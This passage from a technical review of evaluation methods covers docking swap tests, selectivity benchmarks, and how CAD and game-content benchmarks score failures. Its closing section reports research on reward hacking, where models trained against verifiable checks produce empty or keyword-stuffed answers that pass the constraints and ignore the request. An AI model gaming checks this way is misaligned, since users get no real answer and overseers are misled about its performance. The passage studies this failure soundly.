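where the sum runs over all the pockets y′ under consideration. Subtracting the second term removes a molecule's general tendency to score well, the a in the swap test. It does not remove b, the tendency of some pockets to give high scores to everything.

### The Delta Score

Calculating that sum means docking every molecule in every pocket. For 100 molecules in each of 100 pockets, that is a million docking runs, compared with 10,000 for the ordinary score. The Delta Score is a cheaper substitute that compares a molecule's own pocket with one other, chosen at random. In the convention used here, higher is better:

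Δ = E(other pocket) − E(own pocket).

A molecule with an energy of −9 in its own pocket and −7 in another has a Δ of −7 − (−9) = 2. For scores where higher means stronger binding, the order of subtraction is reversed.

Readers have to check the sign in each paper. Ren and colleagues subtracted in the opposite order, so lower was better. In the 2024 paper, higher is better in the final formula and the results table, but the accompanying text describes a smaller value as better.

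The averages from Gao and colleagues show how much of each model's improvement was specific to the pocket. The column for another pocket is calculated by subtracting the Delta Score from the own-pocket score:

| Molecules | Own pocket | Another pocket | Delta Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, from the training set | 5.73 | 5.68 | 0.04 |
| AR | 5.74 | 5.34 | 0.39 |
| Pocket2Mol | 5.95 | 5.51 | 0.44 |
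| DrugGPS | 6.55 | 6.06 | 0.49 |
| TargetDiff | 6.67 | 6.33 | 0.34 |
| DecompDiff | 7.10 | 6.75 | 0.35 |
| SBE-Diff | 6.82 | 6.26 | 0.55 |
| Reference ligands | 6.63 | 5.47 | 1.16 |

DecompDiff's molecules scored 1.38 better than random ones in their own pockets and about 1.07 better in other pockets. Roughly three-quarters of the improvement therefore did not depend on the target pocket, which supports the Bayesian explanation. The reference ligands scored worse than random molecules in other pockets, so their scores in their own pockets came from a better match.

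The 30% figures can mislead, because a score no better than a blind baseline's does not prove that a generator ignores its target. In the table, AR did no better than random molecules on the ordinary score, but its Delta Score was 0.39, compared with 0.04 for random molecules. AR's molecules were weaker binders in general but better suited to their own pockets, and the two effects cancelled out. Shape2mol is more likely to be ignoring its target, because its Delta Score in the 2023 paper was −0.05, no better than the 0.02 for random molecules.

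Gao and colleagues' SBE-Diff adds guidance from a network trained to match molecules with their own pockets. It raised TargetDiff's Delta Score from 0.34 to 0.55, still less than half the reference ligands' score.

### SelectBench

A drug that binds to the wrong protein can cause side effects, so drug designers care about which other proteins a molecule binds as well as how many. Rajaonson, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Selectivity of Generative Models in Structure-Based Drug Design*, introduced SelectBench to test this with three tasks:

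- **Case** has five pairs of proteins from published drug research. In one, the molecule should bind PARP1, a cancer target, and avoid the closely related PARP2, whose inhibition can harm blood cells.
- **Safety** has five targets and a panel of up to 85 protein structures linked to harmful drug reactions. The highest-risk structures form a priority panel of 22.
- **XL** has 9,900 pairs of pockets from CrossDocked2020, which the researchers grouped into easy, medium and hard by similarity. They evaluated 100 of the 9,834 easy pairs and all 66 of the others.

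For each pair of an intended pocket and a pocket to avoid, a generator produces 100 valid molecules, and a docking program scores them in both. To make pockets comparable, Rajaonson and colleagues dock the same 128 drug-like molecules in each one and convert every score s to

z = (s − μ) / σ,

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation for the 128 molecules in that pocket. This removes the b in the swap test and also corrects for pockets whose scores are more spread out. A molecule succeeds if its normalized Δ is greater than 1, which means that its score in the intended pocket is better by at least one standard deviation.

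Ligands already tested in the laboratory show why normalization is necessary. The researchers docked nine molecules from earlier work on selective PARP1 inhibitors in PARP1 and PARP2. The average raw Δ was −0.03, which incorrectly indicates a slight preference for PARP2. After normalization, the average was 0.21, and six of the nine molecules favored PARP1. The researchers also checked the related proteins CDK9 and CDK2. Three of four molecules known to be selective for CDK9 had a positive normalized Δ, compared with one of four non-selective molecules.

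The benchmark tested nine generators, including two designed for selectivity, CMD-GEN and SpecLig. In the Case task, success rates rarely exceeded 50%, and the two specialized models were no better on average than the others. They tended to do better on the Safety task, where the proteins to avoid are less similar to the target. Rajaonson and colleagues also used classifier-free guidance and a related method to steer three of the ordinary models away from an off-target pocket. The gains were modest, and neither method was clearly better.

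On the priority safety panel, molecules from several generators scored better against the intended pocket than against the comparison structure in more than half of the individual comparisons. Almost no molecules from any method scored better against the intended pocket than against all 22 structures by the required margin.

### How far the low scores reflect the generators

The checks on laboratory-tested ligands make SelectBench's success rates hard to interpret as absolute figures. Only one of the nine PARP1 molecules passed the strict test, so a generator whose molecules were all as selective as those nine would score about 11% on that pair. The researchers chose the strict margin because they preferred missing some selective molecules to accepting non-selective ones.

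A generator that ignores the target would not score zero either. Suppose its molecules resembled the 128 reference molecules, and their normalized scores in two pockets were normally distributed with correlation r. The difference between the two scores would have a standard deviation of √(2(1 − r)). It would exceed 1 for about 24% of molecules if r were 0, 16% if r were 0.5, and 6% if r were 0.8.

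Similar pockets should give similar scores, so even a blind generator, which ignores the pocket, would succeed less often on the hard pairs than on the easy ones. SelectBench's generators show the same decline, which confirms that the hard pairs are harder but doesn't show that the generators use the pocket less on them. A blind baseline at each level of difficulty would help separate these two effects.

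Beating all 22 structures is hard for any molecule. A molecule with an independent 90% chance of beating each structure would beat all of them only about 10% of the time. Noise makes this harder, because one bad estimate is enough to fail a molecule, and Rajaonson and colleagues used the docking program's lowest search effort for the Safety task. Near-zero success is a reason not to rely on these generators for safety, but only weak evidence that they ignore the pocket.

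### Separating the possible explanations

A generator can use the target pocket and still produce a molecule that binds to other pockets. Each row of the matrix shows whether a molecule scores higher in its own pocket than in the others, which tests selectivity. Each column shows whether the molecule designed for a pocket scores higher there than molecules designed for other pockets, which tests whether the generator used the target. In the earlier example, the molecule designed for pocket 1 scores higher in both other pockets than in its own, but it still scores higher in pocket 1 than the other two molecules do.

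Only 2 of 20 molecules scored best in their own pocket when each molecule's scores were compared across pockets (within a row). This shows that most of them were not selective by the docking program's estimate, but it is much weaker evidence that the generator ignored its pockets. The test set has 100 pockets, so random ranking would put a molecule's own pocket first only 1% of the time, or for an average of 0.2 molecules in 20. Ren and colleagues also report that only about a quarter of the molecules had more than ten pockets with better scores. For the other three quarters or so, the molecule's own pocket was among the top 11, which would happen 11% of the time by chance.

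Even these figures do not prove that the generator used the pocket, because the researchers picked the best of 100 molecules for each pocket. Applying the same selection to random molecules would show how much of the preference comes from selection.

Different comparisons test the other explanations for a good score:

| Possible explanation | Comparison that tests it |
|---|---|
| The docking program favours this molecule everywhere | Dock the same molecule in unrelated pockets |
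| The pocket gives high scores to most molecules | Dock a fixed set of ordinary molecules in the same pocket |
| The generator used only the pocket's size | Use a blind generator with the same number of atoms |
| Picking the best of many attempts made the difference | Pick the best of the same number from a blind generator |
| The generator shaped the molecule to this pocket | Regenerate with a different pocket and dock both molecules in the original |

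Related pockets are expected to share some ligands, so a molecule that binds two nearly identical pockets may be an excellent match for its target and still lower D and retrieval accuracy. A builder testing whether the generator used the target should therefore compare unrelated pockets, or at least report related ones separately. A test of selectivity should include related pockets, along with known selective ligands to show what score is realistic.

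These comparisons depend on docking, which is only an estimate. A second scoring method helps, and SelectBench also uses Boltz-2. It ranks molecules separately for each protein because Boltz-2's predicted binding probabilities are not comparable between proteins. Establishing which proteins a molecule binds would require laboratory measurements.

### A generator that clearly uses its target

Gharbi and Mercado (2026), in *TACFormer*, tested a generator of PROTACs, molecules that bind a target protein at one end and an enzyme at the other so that the cell destroys the protein. Their model receives the target's amino acid sequence and writes a molecule as a string of characters. They also trained a version on matching data without the target. Average validity was 98.7% with the target and 99.1% without it, so the validity rate did not measure whether the model used the target.

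Gharbi and Mercado's first test swaps the target and measures the model's own probabilities, so it needs no docking program. For a known molecule that was not in the training data, they calculated the average negative log-probability per token, first with the correct protein and then with each of the others. They excluded any other protein that the molecule was known to target, so that a shared ligand would not count as a mistake. The average was lower with the correct protein for all 20 proteins tested, by a mean of 0.42. In geometric mean, each token was therefore about 1.5 times as probable with the correct protein as with a wrong one.

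This test can give a positive result even if every output is the same, as in the earlier ten-target example when the informed model's decoder picked the most likely answer. Gharbi and Mercado therefore also examined generated molecules. For each one, they found the five most similar known PROTACs that had been held out of training and counted how many targeted the requested protein. The share averaged 84.7%, compared with about 5% for the version without the protein. The known molecules themselves scored 92.3%, a realistic upper reference point.

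Such a comparison works only if molecules that target the same protein resemble one another because of that protein. PROTACs can also look alike because they use the same enzyme. The researchers tested this by shuffling the protein labels among molecules that use the same enzyme. Nearby molecules shared a protein far more often with the real labels than with the shuffled ones, so the enzyme did not explain the pattern.

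The reference figures also help explain differences between proteins. For MAP4K1, the generated molecules scored 61.6%, but known molecules scored only 70.0%. The shortfall was much larger for SMARCA4, where the generated molecules scored 27.4% and the known ones 77.4%. SMARCA4 is closely related to SMARCA2, which is also among the 20 proteins, so some of the molecules that missed SMARCA4 may resemble SMARCA2 ligands.

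These results show that the target affects the output, but as Gharbi and Mercado point out, neither test provides evidence of binding, selectivity or the ability to destroy a protein. A model could do well by memorizing the typical chemistry for each protein and making small changes. The test excludes exact copies of training molecules but would accept AddCarbon's near copies. Results were much weaker for four proteins withheld from training. On average, 30.5% of similar molecules targeted the requested protein, compared with 99.3% for known molecules. On the probability test, two of the four proteins had negative results and the average was almost exactly zero.

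A swap test could also help explain BrickGPT's results. It would score each of the model's 100 BrickBench builds on the questions for the other 99 prompts and compare the average with 2.4%. The result might be unclear because so few questions are satisfied. Since BrickGPT is a language model, a program can also calculate the probability it assigns to a brick structure given the structure's own caption and given other captions. If the correct caption makes the structure more probable, BrickGPT has learned to use captions, even if eight types of brick are too few to build most of what the BrickBench prompts describe. Repeating the test with unfamiliar captions would show whether that ability extends beyond BrickGPT's training categories.

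### Targets with no reference data

Some generators have to produce combinations that nobody has observed. A biologist might want to predict how a cell type looks after a genetic change, when real images exist for that cell type and for that change but not for the two together. Most measures of image fidelity need real examples of the target.

*Assessing Sample Quality in Conditional Generation under Compositional Shift* (Demirel, Maiorca et al., 2026) proves that no score based only on the observed data can certify full fidelity to a missing combination, unless one assumes something about how the missing combination relates to the observed ones. Two possible worlds can agree on every observed combination and differ on the missing one. The data would be the same in both worlds, so a score calculated from those data could not show which images are right.

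A weaker test is still possible, because the data can show whether an image is closer to each requested attribute than to the alternatives. A network turns the image into a vector y. For attribute k with requested value t, the researchers calculate

Mₖ = dₖ(y, t) − min dₖ(y, v),

where dₖ is the distance from y to the average real image with a given value, and the minimum is over all values v other than t. A negative result means that the image is closest to the requested value. This is a swap test on one attribute at a time.

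Suppose the request is for a smiling face with glasses. If the image is at distance 4 from the average smiling face and 9 from the average unsmiling one, its margin for smiling is 4 − 9 = −5, so it passes on smiling. If the same image is at distance 6 from the average face with glasses and 5 from the average face without them, its margin for glasses is 6 − 5 = +1, so it fails on glasses.

The data must make it possible to tell the attributes apart. If everyone in the dataset who smiles wears glasses and nobody else does, no calculation can separate the effect of the smile from that of the glasses. Demirel and colleagues show that the data need only include one baseline combination and examples that change each attribute to each of its other values while the rest stay at the baseline. In an experiment on face photographs with four yes/no attributes, the training data contained the baseline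 and the four combinations with one attribute changed. The other 11 of the 16 combinations were new to the generator.

The practical version averages all real images with a given attribute value, because using only those near the baseline would leave too few. It also measures how closely the image resembles real data in general, since an image can have the right attributes and still look nothing like a real cell or face. Demirel and colleagues tested the combined score on microscope images of cells, including 25 combinations that they had real images of but had withheld from training. They report that images selected by this score preserved realistic cell structure better and were more useful for training other models.

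An image can still pass every attribute test and be wrong. If a genetic change affects one cell type differently from all the others, an image might show that cell type correctly but with the change's usual effect. Detecting the error requires real data for that combination or a justified assumption about how the two attributes interact.

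## Choosing denominators and reporting the scores

A benchmark builder has to combine the validity results and fidelity scores for individual outputs into figures that readers can compare. The main difficulty is how to score failures. A CAD program that crashes produces no shape, so there is no overlap to measure. The builder can leave that target out of the average or give it a low score, and this choice can determine which system ranks first.

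Suppose two systems attempt the same 100 target shapes. System A always returns a valid shape, and its mean overlap with the target is 0.40. System B returns a valid shape for only 40 targets, but its mean overlap on those is 0.80. If success requires a valid shape with an overlap of at least 0.7, A succeeds on 5 targets and B on 36.

| Summary | A | B | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid-only score: mean over valid outputs | 0.40 | 0.80 | B |
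| All-input score: mean over all 100 targets, with 0 for each failure | 0.40 | 0.32 | A |
| Joint success rate: share of all 100 targets with a successful output | 5% | 36% | B |

Someone who needs a shape for every target, however rough, would prefer A, while someone who can use only close matches would prefer B, which supplies about seven times as many. The valid-only score is a poor guide on its own, because a system could score 0.95 by completing one easy target and failing on the other 99.

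B's lead in joint success depends on the threshold. B has only 40 valid outputs, so A would lead at any threshold that more than 40 of A's outputs reach.

The all-input score depends on the value given to a failure. If v is the validity rate, m the valid-only score and k the value of each failure, then

S = vm + (1 − v)k.

A's score is 0.40 for any k, and B's is 0.32 + 0.6k, so B overtakes A once k exceeds about 0.13. Giving each failure 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1 would put B first, even though that score may look harsh.

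### Separate rates and the joint rate

A results table may state that 70% of a system's outputs are valid and 60% are faithful. If the system attempted 100 targets, all 60 faithful outputs could be among the 70 valid ones, for a joint success rate of 60%. Alternatively, the 30 invalid outputs could all be faithful, which leaves only 30 that are both. In general, for a validity rate v and a faithful share f,

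max(0, v + f − 1) ≤ joint success rate ≤ min(v, f).

Multiplying the rates gives 42%, which is correct only if validity and fidelity are independent. The range applies where invalid outputs can still be faithful, as in BrickBench. If "60% faithful" instead means 60% of the valid outputs, the joint rate is exactly 42%. Readers need to know the denominator of each percentage, which is the number of outputs or targets it is calculated from.

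Mallis, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Text-to-CAD Evaluation with CADTests*, measure the joint rate of validity and fidelity directly. Their benchmark has 200 parts, each with a short prompt and a detailed one. A language model turned each prompt into about 15 tests, such as whether a disc has exactly four holes. An output passes only if it satisfies every test, and a program that fails to run fails them all. The researchers object to averaging Chamfer distance or overlap over valid outputs alone, because each system is then scored on a different set of targets.

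They also report the share of requirements that an output meets, which gives partial credit. These are some of the results for detailed prompts:

| System | Valid | Requirements met | Passed every test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text2CAD | 99.5% | 40.5% | 2.5% |
| CADCodeVerify, using GPT-4.1 | 97.5% | 79.4% | 41.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, given ten examples | 84.5% | 74.4% | 51.0% |

Both fidelity columns count failures as zero, but they rank the last two systems differently. Dividing each score by the system's validity rate gives its score on valid parts alone. Claude's valid parts met 88% of their requirements and passed every test 60% of the time, compared with 81% and 42% for CADCodeVerify, a method in which a model checks its own work. Assuming the failed targets were no harder than the rest, each invalid part lost Claude about 0.88 of a point in partial credit but only 0.60 in the pass rate,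 which is why the rankings differ.

A joint rate is only as reliable as its test of fidelity. Mallis and colleagues checked their tests on deliberately faulty parts that were not used to write the tests. The tests caught 78.7% of these parts for detailed prompts and 73.0% for short ones, so some outputs that pass every test are probably wrong.

### Zeros and medians in CADBench

*CADBench* (Doris, Sony and colleagues, 2026) has 18,000 shapes, which systems must reconstruct as CAD programs from pictures or three-dimensional meshes. It tests eleven systems and uses different denominators for different measures. It reports the median overlap over all targets, counting each failure as zero, but the median Chamfer distance over valid outputs only. One possible reason is that zero is the worst possible overlap, whereas distance has no maximum to assign to a failure.

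On 3,000 mechanical parts, each shown in a single picture, the two measures ranked these models in opposite orders:

| Model | Valid | Median overlap, failures as 0 | Median Chamfer distance, valid only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 44.7% | 0.000 | 0.086 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 81.4% | 0.505 | 0.095 |

GPT-5.4 leads on distance (lower is better) but has the worst possible median overlap, zero. More than half its programs failed, and failures count as zero overlap, so the median is zero regardless of how good the other shapes are.

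The median with zeros is also unusually sensitive to validity. When the share of valid outputs, v, is above one half, the median equals the 1 − 1/(2v) quantile of the valid outputs' scores. This is the 39th percentile for Claude and would be the 17th at 60% validity. At 50% validity or below, the median is zero. It therefore stays at zero when a system improves from 10% to 45% validity, but becomes positive when validity rises from 45% to 60%.

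This affects much of GPT-5.4's overall result. CADBench averages the medians of 14 groups of shapes, and GPT-5.4's median overlap is zero in seven of them, which contain 11,000 of the 18,000 shapes. Its overall overlap is 0.158, compared with 0.354 for CAD-Coder, a specialized model whose outputs are valid about 95% of the time. With failures left out, GPT-5.4 has the better Chamfer distance, at 0.109 compared with CAD-Coder's 0.157 (lower is better).

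A builder can include failures in the distance scores by treating each one as infinitely far from its target. The median stays finite as long as more than half the outputs are valid. On the mechanical parts, Claude's median would be the 61st percentile of its valid distances, and GPT-5.4 would have no finite median. Both measures would then rank Claude first.

### Near-worst scores in *ExpConCAD*

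Another option is to give a failure the score of a poor but valid output. Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026) did this in *ExpConCAD* when testing their method for turning vague descriptions into CAD programs. They gave each failure the 10th percentile of valid outputs' scores for overlap and the 90th percentile for Chamfer distance.

They also publish valid-only scores, so readers can compare the two approaches. The table covers four methods that use the Qwen3.5-27B model on 200 difficult descriptions. The last column is calculated from the validity rates and valid-only scores.

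| Method | Invalid | Valid-only overlap | With near-worst scores | With zeros |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompt | 50.5% | 0.356 | 0.233 | 0.176 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 67.0% | 0.353 | 0.206 | 0.116 |
| CADCodeVerify | 13.5% | 0.357 | 0.324 | 0.309 |
| ExpConCAD | 2.0% | 0.347 | 0.343 | 0.340 |

ExpConCAD is last by the valid-only score and first by both all-input scores. Its advantage in overlap comes from completing more targets.

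The near-worst scores considerably reduce the penalty for failing. Each failure of the direct prompt gets an overlap of about 0.11, even though it produced no shape. Each failure of step-by-step reasoning gets about 0.13, which suggests that each method's failure score comes from its own valid outputs. More than half of each method's outputs failed, so the published medians, 0.112 and 0.133, are the scores assigned to failures. Step-by-step reasoning has the higher median even though it fails more often.

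Scoring a system's failures with a value taken from its own outputs can favour a system that completes only the targets it does well. In the example with systems A and B, 36 of B's 40 valid outputs have an overlap of at least 0.7, so its 10th percentile is about 0.7. If each of its 60 failures received that score, B's all-input score would be 0.32 + 0.6 × 0.7, or 0.74. Using the same fixed value for all systems avoids this. Zero is the simplest choice, but the score of a target-blind baseline would also work.

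Some conclusions hold whether failures are excluded or given near-worst scores. A vision-language model also rated how well each shape matched its description, on a scale from 0 to 10. ExpConCAD led CADCodeVerify by 6.34 to 5.60 on valid outputs alone and by 6.26 to 5.11 with failures included. The rating has another weakness, because GPT-5 both judged the shapes and helped select the past examples that ExpConCAD learns from. Without those examples, ExpConCAD's score on valid outputs falls to 5.67, compared with 5.60 for CADCodeVerify.

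### Comparing systems on shared targets

A valid-only comparison is fairer if it uses only the targets that both systems completed. In the example, B would still lead. Only 5 of A's outputs reach 0.7, so even A's best 40 must average less than 0.74, compared with B's 0.80.

Zhan uses shared targets in MIRAGE-CAD and adds a separate score over all inputs. One experiment used 2,923 parts from families withheld from training to compare a version of the system that generates its own construction plan with one that retrieves a plan from a similar training part. Zhan measured fidelity with an F-score based on how many surface points on each shape lie close to the other shape. Because of sampling noise, two samples from the same shape score only about 0.244.

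Both versions had scores for 1,330 parts. On these, the median was 0.162 for generation and 0.111 for retrieval. Generation scored higher on 982 of them and retrieval on 347. When missing scores count as zero, retrieval has the higher mean over all 2,923 parts, at 0.099 to generation's 0.066. Switching from medians to means may explain some of the reversal, but the main reason appears to be that retrieval produced measurable shapes for many more parts. Retrieval is the safer choice for someone who needs a usable file, while generation matches the target better when it works.

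Systems that complete the same number of targets can differ greatly in fidelity. On 400 parts from another source, a retrieval version of MIRAGE-CAD and the specialized model CAD-Recode each produced measurable shapes for 392. On the 369 parts where both had an overlap score, the median score was 0.162 for MIRAGE-CAD and 0.943 for CAD-Recode.

Shared targets work best for comparing two systems. Each additional system can shrink the shared set, and a weak one can remove most of it. The weakest model in CADBench produced valid outputs for 9.9% of the shapes, so a set shared by all eleven systems could include at most 9.9% of them, and those would be mainly easy targets.

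### Reading valid-only scores beside the failure rate

Text2CAD-Bench reports Chamfer distance and overlap for valid outputs only, and Wang and colleagues ask readers to consider them together with the invalidity rate because the scores alone can mislead. In their example, when DeepSeek-V3.2 switched from Python code to a more restrictive command format, its invalidity rate on simple parts rose from 13.3% to 67.3%, while its average overlap among valid outputs appeared to improve from 0.54 to 0.71.

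When failures count as zero, average overlap falls from 0.47 to 0.23. Among valid parts alone, it appears to improve from 0.54 to 0.71, but this could have occurred without any change in the shapes that survived. If the 32.7% of parts that remained valid already averaged 0.71 in Python, the other parts that were valid in Python needed to average only 0.44 to give the original 0.54. Wang and colleagues call this survivorship bias and suggest that future benchmarks compare matched targets or assign worst-case scores to failures.

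Reading two columns together is harder when systems differ on both. On the benchmark's 100 practical designs, MiniMax M2.1 had the highest score for external features, 4.63 out of 10, but only 19 of its outputs were valid. Gemini 3 Flash scored 3.66 with 83 valid outputs. Counting invalid outputs as zero lowers the scores to 0.9 and 3.0. Readers can calculate this only because the paper gives both columns, and most will probably look at the highest score first.

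Retries can also lower the reported failure rate. Wang and colleagues allow up to three retries after an error and count a target as failed only if every attempt fails. If each attempt had an independent 50% chance of working, at least one of the four would work 94% of the time. A validity rate from this procedure is not comparable with one from a single attempt.

### Game content and the choice of targets

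Failures are not the only way for the set of targets to change during an evaluation. The PCG Benchmark, named for procedural content generation, covers 12 tasks in which an algorithm creates game levels, rules or other content. Khalifa, Gallotta and colleagues (2025), in *The Procedural Content Generation Benchmark*, report three percentages for each set of outputs:

- **"Quality"** is the share that pass the task's rules, such as the requirement that a program can complete a level. Most of these rules concern validity.
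- **Controllability** is the share that match requested settings, such as the number of crates in a level of the puzzle game Sokoban. This is a form of fidelity.
- **Diversity** is the share that differ enough from the other outputs.

The diversity percentage can show that a generator repeats itself. In one experiment on Sokoban, a hand-written script produced more playable levels than a genetic algorithm, but most were too similar to count as unique.

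Khalifa and colleagues tested three search algorithms. Each started with 100 random outputs and kept promising ones over 200 generations. One algorithm kept adding random outputs, while an evolution strategy and a genetic algorithm modified earlier ones. The researchers ran each algorithm with three objectives. The first used only the "quality" score q, which is 1 when an output passes every rule. The second added the controllability score t:

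f = q/2 if q < 1,
f = (q + t)/2 if q = 1.

Controllability therefore counts toward the score only after an output passes every rule. A level with q = 0.9 and t = 1 matches its settings perfectly but scores 0.45. A playable level that does not match its settings at all scores 0.50, so the search ranks it higher. The third objective adds diversity once both q and t are 1.

In most tasks, more of the final outputs matched their settings under the second or third objective than under the first. Rewarding diversity as well sometimes raised the number further. This happened with the genetic algorithm on bullet patterns for the shooting game *Talakat*, and with the evolution strategy on *MiniDungeons* levels.

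The second objective had little effect on controllability when the rules were too hard to satisfy. No final level for *Super Mario Bros.* or *Lode Runner* passed every rule. Since the algorithms keep their best outputs, the reward for controllability almost certainly never applied. On *Lode Runner*, every run of the random search ended with a few levels that matched their settings. Under the second objective, only one of the evolution strategy's ten runs and three of the genetic algorithm's ended with any matching levels.

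The controllability results have another limitation. The program paired each initial output with random settings, which stayed fixed during the search. Khalifa and colleagues note that the selection process favours outputs whose settings are easy to satisfy. The final population could therefore contain easier targets than the initial one.

Suppose one crate is requested for half of the 100 initial levels and four crates for the other half. An algorithm satisfies the one-crate request 80% of the time and the four-crate request 10% of the time, for an overall rate of 45%. If the search then keeps 90 levels with the one-crate request and 10 with the four-crate request, the overall rate rises to 73%, although the algorithm is no better at satisfying either request.

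Khalifa and colleagues suggest fixing the settings in future experiments instead of pairing them with outputs during the search. The builder should choose the full list of targets before the run and require a result for each one, so that the search can discard unsuccessful attempts without dropping a target. A valid-only score also drops targets, because it leaves out the hard ones on which a system fails.

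### One score or several

A single score makes it harder to choose a favourable measure after seeing the results. It also requires the builder to decide how much a failure should lower the score. The joint success rate, which MathAtlas uses as its main score, also has a clear practical meaning because it is the share of requests that yield a usable output.

A single score can hide why a system did poorly. A joint success rate of 40% could come from a system that is valid on 40% of targets and always faithful when valid, or from one that is always valid but faithful only 40% of the time. The first needs to produce fewer invalid outputs, and the second needs to follow its targets more closely. Joint rates are also little use for comparing weak systems if nearly all of them score zero.

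CADBench shows why separate measures are useful. When Doris and colleagues added noise to the input meshes, the validity rate of the CADEvolve system rose from 96.7% to 99.1%, while its overlap fell from 0.707 to 0.130. Together, the two scores show that the outputs got worse and that broken programs were not the cause.

Averaging validity and fidelity with fixed weights is a poor compromise. With equal weights, BrickGPT's 100% validity and 2.4% of questions satisfied on BrickBench would average 51%, and any generator that always returns the same valid block would score at least 50%. Multiplying the validity rate by the fidelity score on valid outputs avoids this problem. The product equals the fidelity score over all inputs when failures count as zero.

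It is best to choose one main score before the run and publish its components beside it. Joint success is usually the right main score when an output is either usable or not. The all-input mean is better when partial matches are useful, as they might be to a designer who plans to edit the result. If changing the score assigned to failures changes the ranking of the systems, the text should state the score at which this happens.

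### A model results table

The table below completes the example with systems A and B. The target-blind baseline returns the same block for every target. Its scores, the figures for other targets, and A's score on shared targets are invented.

| System | Valid | Overlap, valid only | Overlap, all targets | Overlap with other targets | Overlap, 40 shared targets | Joint success (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
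| A | 100/100 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.55 | 5% (2–11%) |
| B | 40/100 | 0.80 | 0.32 | 0.08 | 0.80 | 36% (27–46%) |
| Target-blind baseline | 100/100 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0% (0–4%) |

Failures score zero in the all-target and other-target columns. The baseline reaches an overlap of 0.20, half of A's score, without any knowledge of the target. Outputs from both A and B match their own targets better than other targets, so the outputs depend on what A and B were asked to make. B is more accurate on the targets it completes, and A's advantage in the all-target column comes from the 60 targets that B fails.

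The intervals use Wilson's method, which also works for rates near 0% or 100%. When two systems are tested on the same targets, a paired test is more sensitive than checking whether their intervals overlap. McNemar's test, which Zhan uses for validity, uses only the targets on which one system succeeds and the other fails. If A and B both succeed on three targets, B alone succeeds on 33 and A alone on 2. A split this uneven would occur less than once in ten million times if each system were equally likely to win each of those 35 targets. These methods measure the uncertainty from the choice of targets, but not how much the result would change if the developers retrained the system. Zhan acknowledges this limitation for MIRAGE-CAD, since each version was trained only once.

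A report should state at least the following:

1. **Targets.** The number of targets, how the builder chose them, and whether the list was final before the run.
2. **Attempts.** The number of attempts and retries per target, and how the system or builder selected the output to score.
3. **Failures.** The number of outputs that were missing, invalid, or valid but impossible for the scoring program to measure.
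4. **Averages.** The denominator of each score, whether it is a mean or a median, and the value assigned to a failure.
5. **Fidelity.** A valid-only score and an all-input score for each main measure.
6. **Joint success.** The share of all targets with an output that is valid and faithful, and the threshold or tests that define "faithful".
7. **Reference scores.** The results of a target-blind baseline and of a perfect copy or a human-made design, from the same scoring program.
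8. **Uncertainty.** An interval for each main score, a paired comparison between systems, and the number of training runs.
9. **Individual results.** A file with the validity result and fidelity score for every target, including failures, so that readers can recalculate the scores with a different denominator or penalty.

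## When the checks become a training reward

A check that a program can run quickly is useful for training as well as scoring. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model writes responses, a program checks them, and training makes passing responses more likely. If the check ignores part of the target, the model can earn more reward without matching the target any better, or even while matching it less closely. Researchers call this reward hacking.

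Much of the evidence comes from instruction following. A typical prompt combines a request, such as a recipe for tiramisu, with constraints that a program can verify, such as a word limit or a ban on repeating words. Only the constraints are tested, so a reply can pass without containing a recipe.

### How a check favours empty answers

Most of the experiments below use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The model writes several responses to the same prompt, a program gives each a reward, and training makes the responses with above-average rewards more likely. An empty pass gets the same reward as a full answer that passes, so the reward doesn't favour the full answer, and the empty pass is easier to produce.

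Suppose a model gives full answers 90% of the time and one-word answers 10% of the time. The constraint forbids repeated words, so only 20% of full answers pass, compared with 90% of one-word answers. Suppose also that training changes how often the model writes each kind but doesn't teach it to write full answers that pass. If each round of training changes the model's mix of answers to match the mix among those that passed, the share of one-word answers rises from 10% to 33%, then 69%, then 91%, and the pass rate rises from 27% to 84%. A filter also favours simple outputs, but training makes the model itself produce more of them.

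### IFBench and over-weighted constraints

*Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025) introduced IFBench, a benchmark of 300 prompts with 58 kinds of constraint, such as keeping a 2:1 ratio of statements to questions. Many models did well on IFEval, an older benchmark with 25 kinds of constraint, and IFBench tests whether they can follow unfamiliar ones. The researchers also trained models with the checks as the reward. The table shows the results for Tülu 3 8B, including a second version trained with the addition of a reward model, which predicts how good a response is. AlpacaEval 2 uses a model to judge replies to general requests.

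| Training | IFEval | IFBench | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 81.1 | 25.5 | 33.5 |
| Checks only | 92.2 | 44.6 | 21.3 |
| Checks and reward model | 86.1 | 30 | 31.6 |

Training on checks alone raised both constraint scores and lowered the AlpacaEval score by more than a third. In a separate test, GPT-4.1 rated responses to IFEval and IFBench prompts on how well they answered the request with its constraints removed. It rated the starting model's responses higher than the trained model's.

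In one example, an over-trained model was asked what price cut would maximize a flower shop's profit, in a response with at least 972 words, six highlighted sections and several unrelated keywords. It repeated the keywords in bold over and over and did none of the calculation.

An answer that addresses the request can still get a lower rating, because some constraints make a good answer harder to write. For example, a constraint might require each word of a summary to start with the next letter of the alphabet. Pyatkin and colleagues checked their prompts by hand to remove those where a model could satisfy the request or the constraint but not both, but milder conflicts remain.

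Their remedy combines the reward from the checks, V, with the reward model's score, S:

F = V + 1 if V > 0 and S > 7,
F = V − 0.5 if V > 0 and S ≤ 7,
F = V if V ≤ 0.

This version avoided most of the loss on AlpacaEval but kept only 4.5 of the 19.1 points that training on checks alone had gained on IFBench.

### The missing term in the reward

*Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026) found signs of the same problem in leading models. Yoon, Seo and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro rate from 1 to 10 how well each response to an IFBench prompt answered the request. The rating covers relevance, accuracy, depth and creativity, so it measures fidelity and some design quality. Models that satisfied more constraints tended to have lower ratings. All the models they tested without the constraints answered well, and adding the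 constraints lowered the ratings most for the models that satisfied the most constraints.

DeepSeek V4 Pro's response to one request, for example, was rated 9.33. When the prompt also required exactly five numbers, the model replied "No. 0 1 2 3 4". That reply counts as a success on IFBench but was rated 2.00.

Yoon and colleagues explain the problem with Bayes' rule. Let q be the request, r the constraints and x a response. Then

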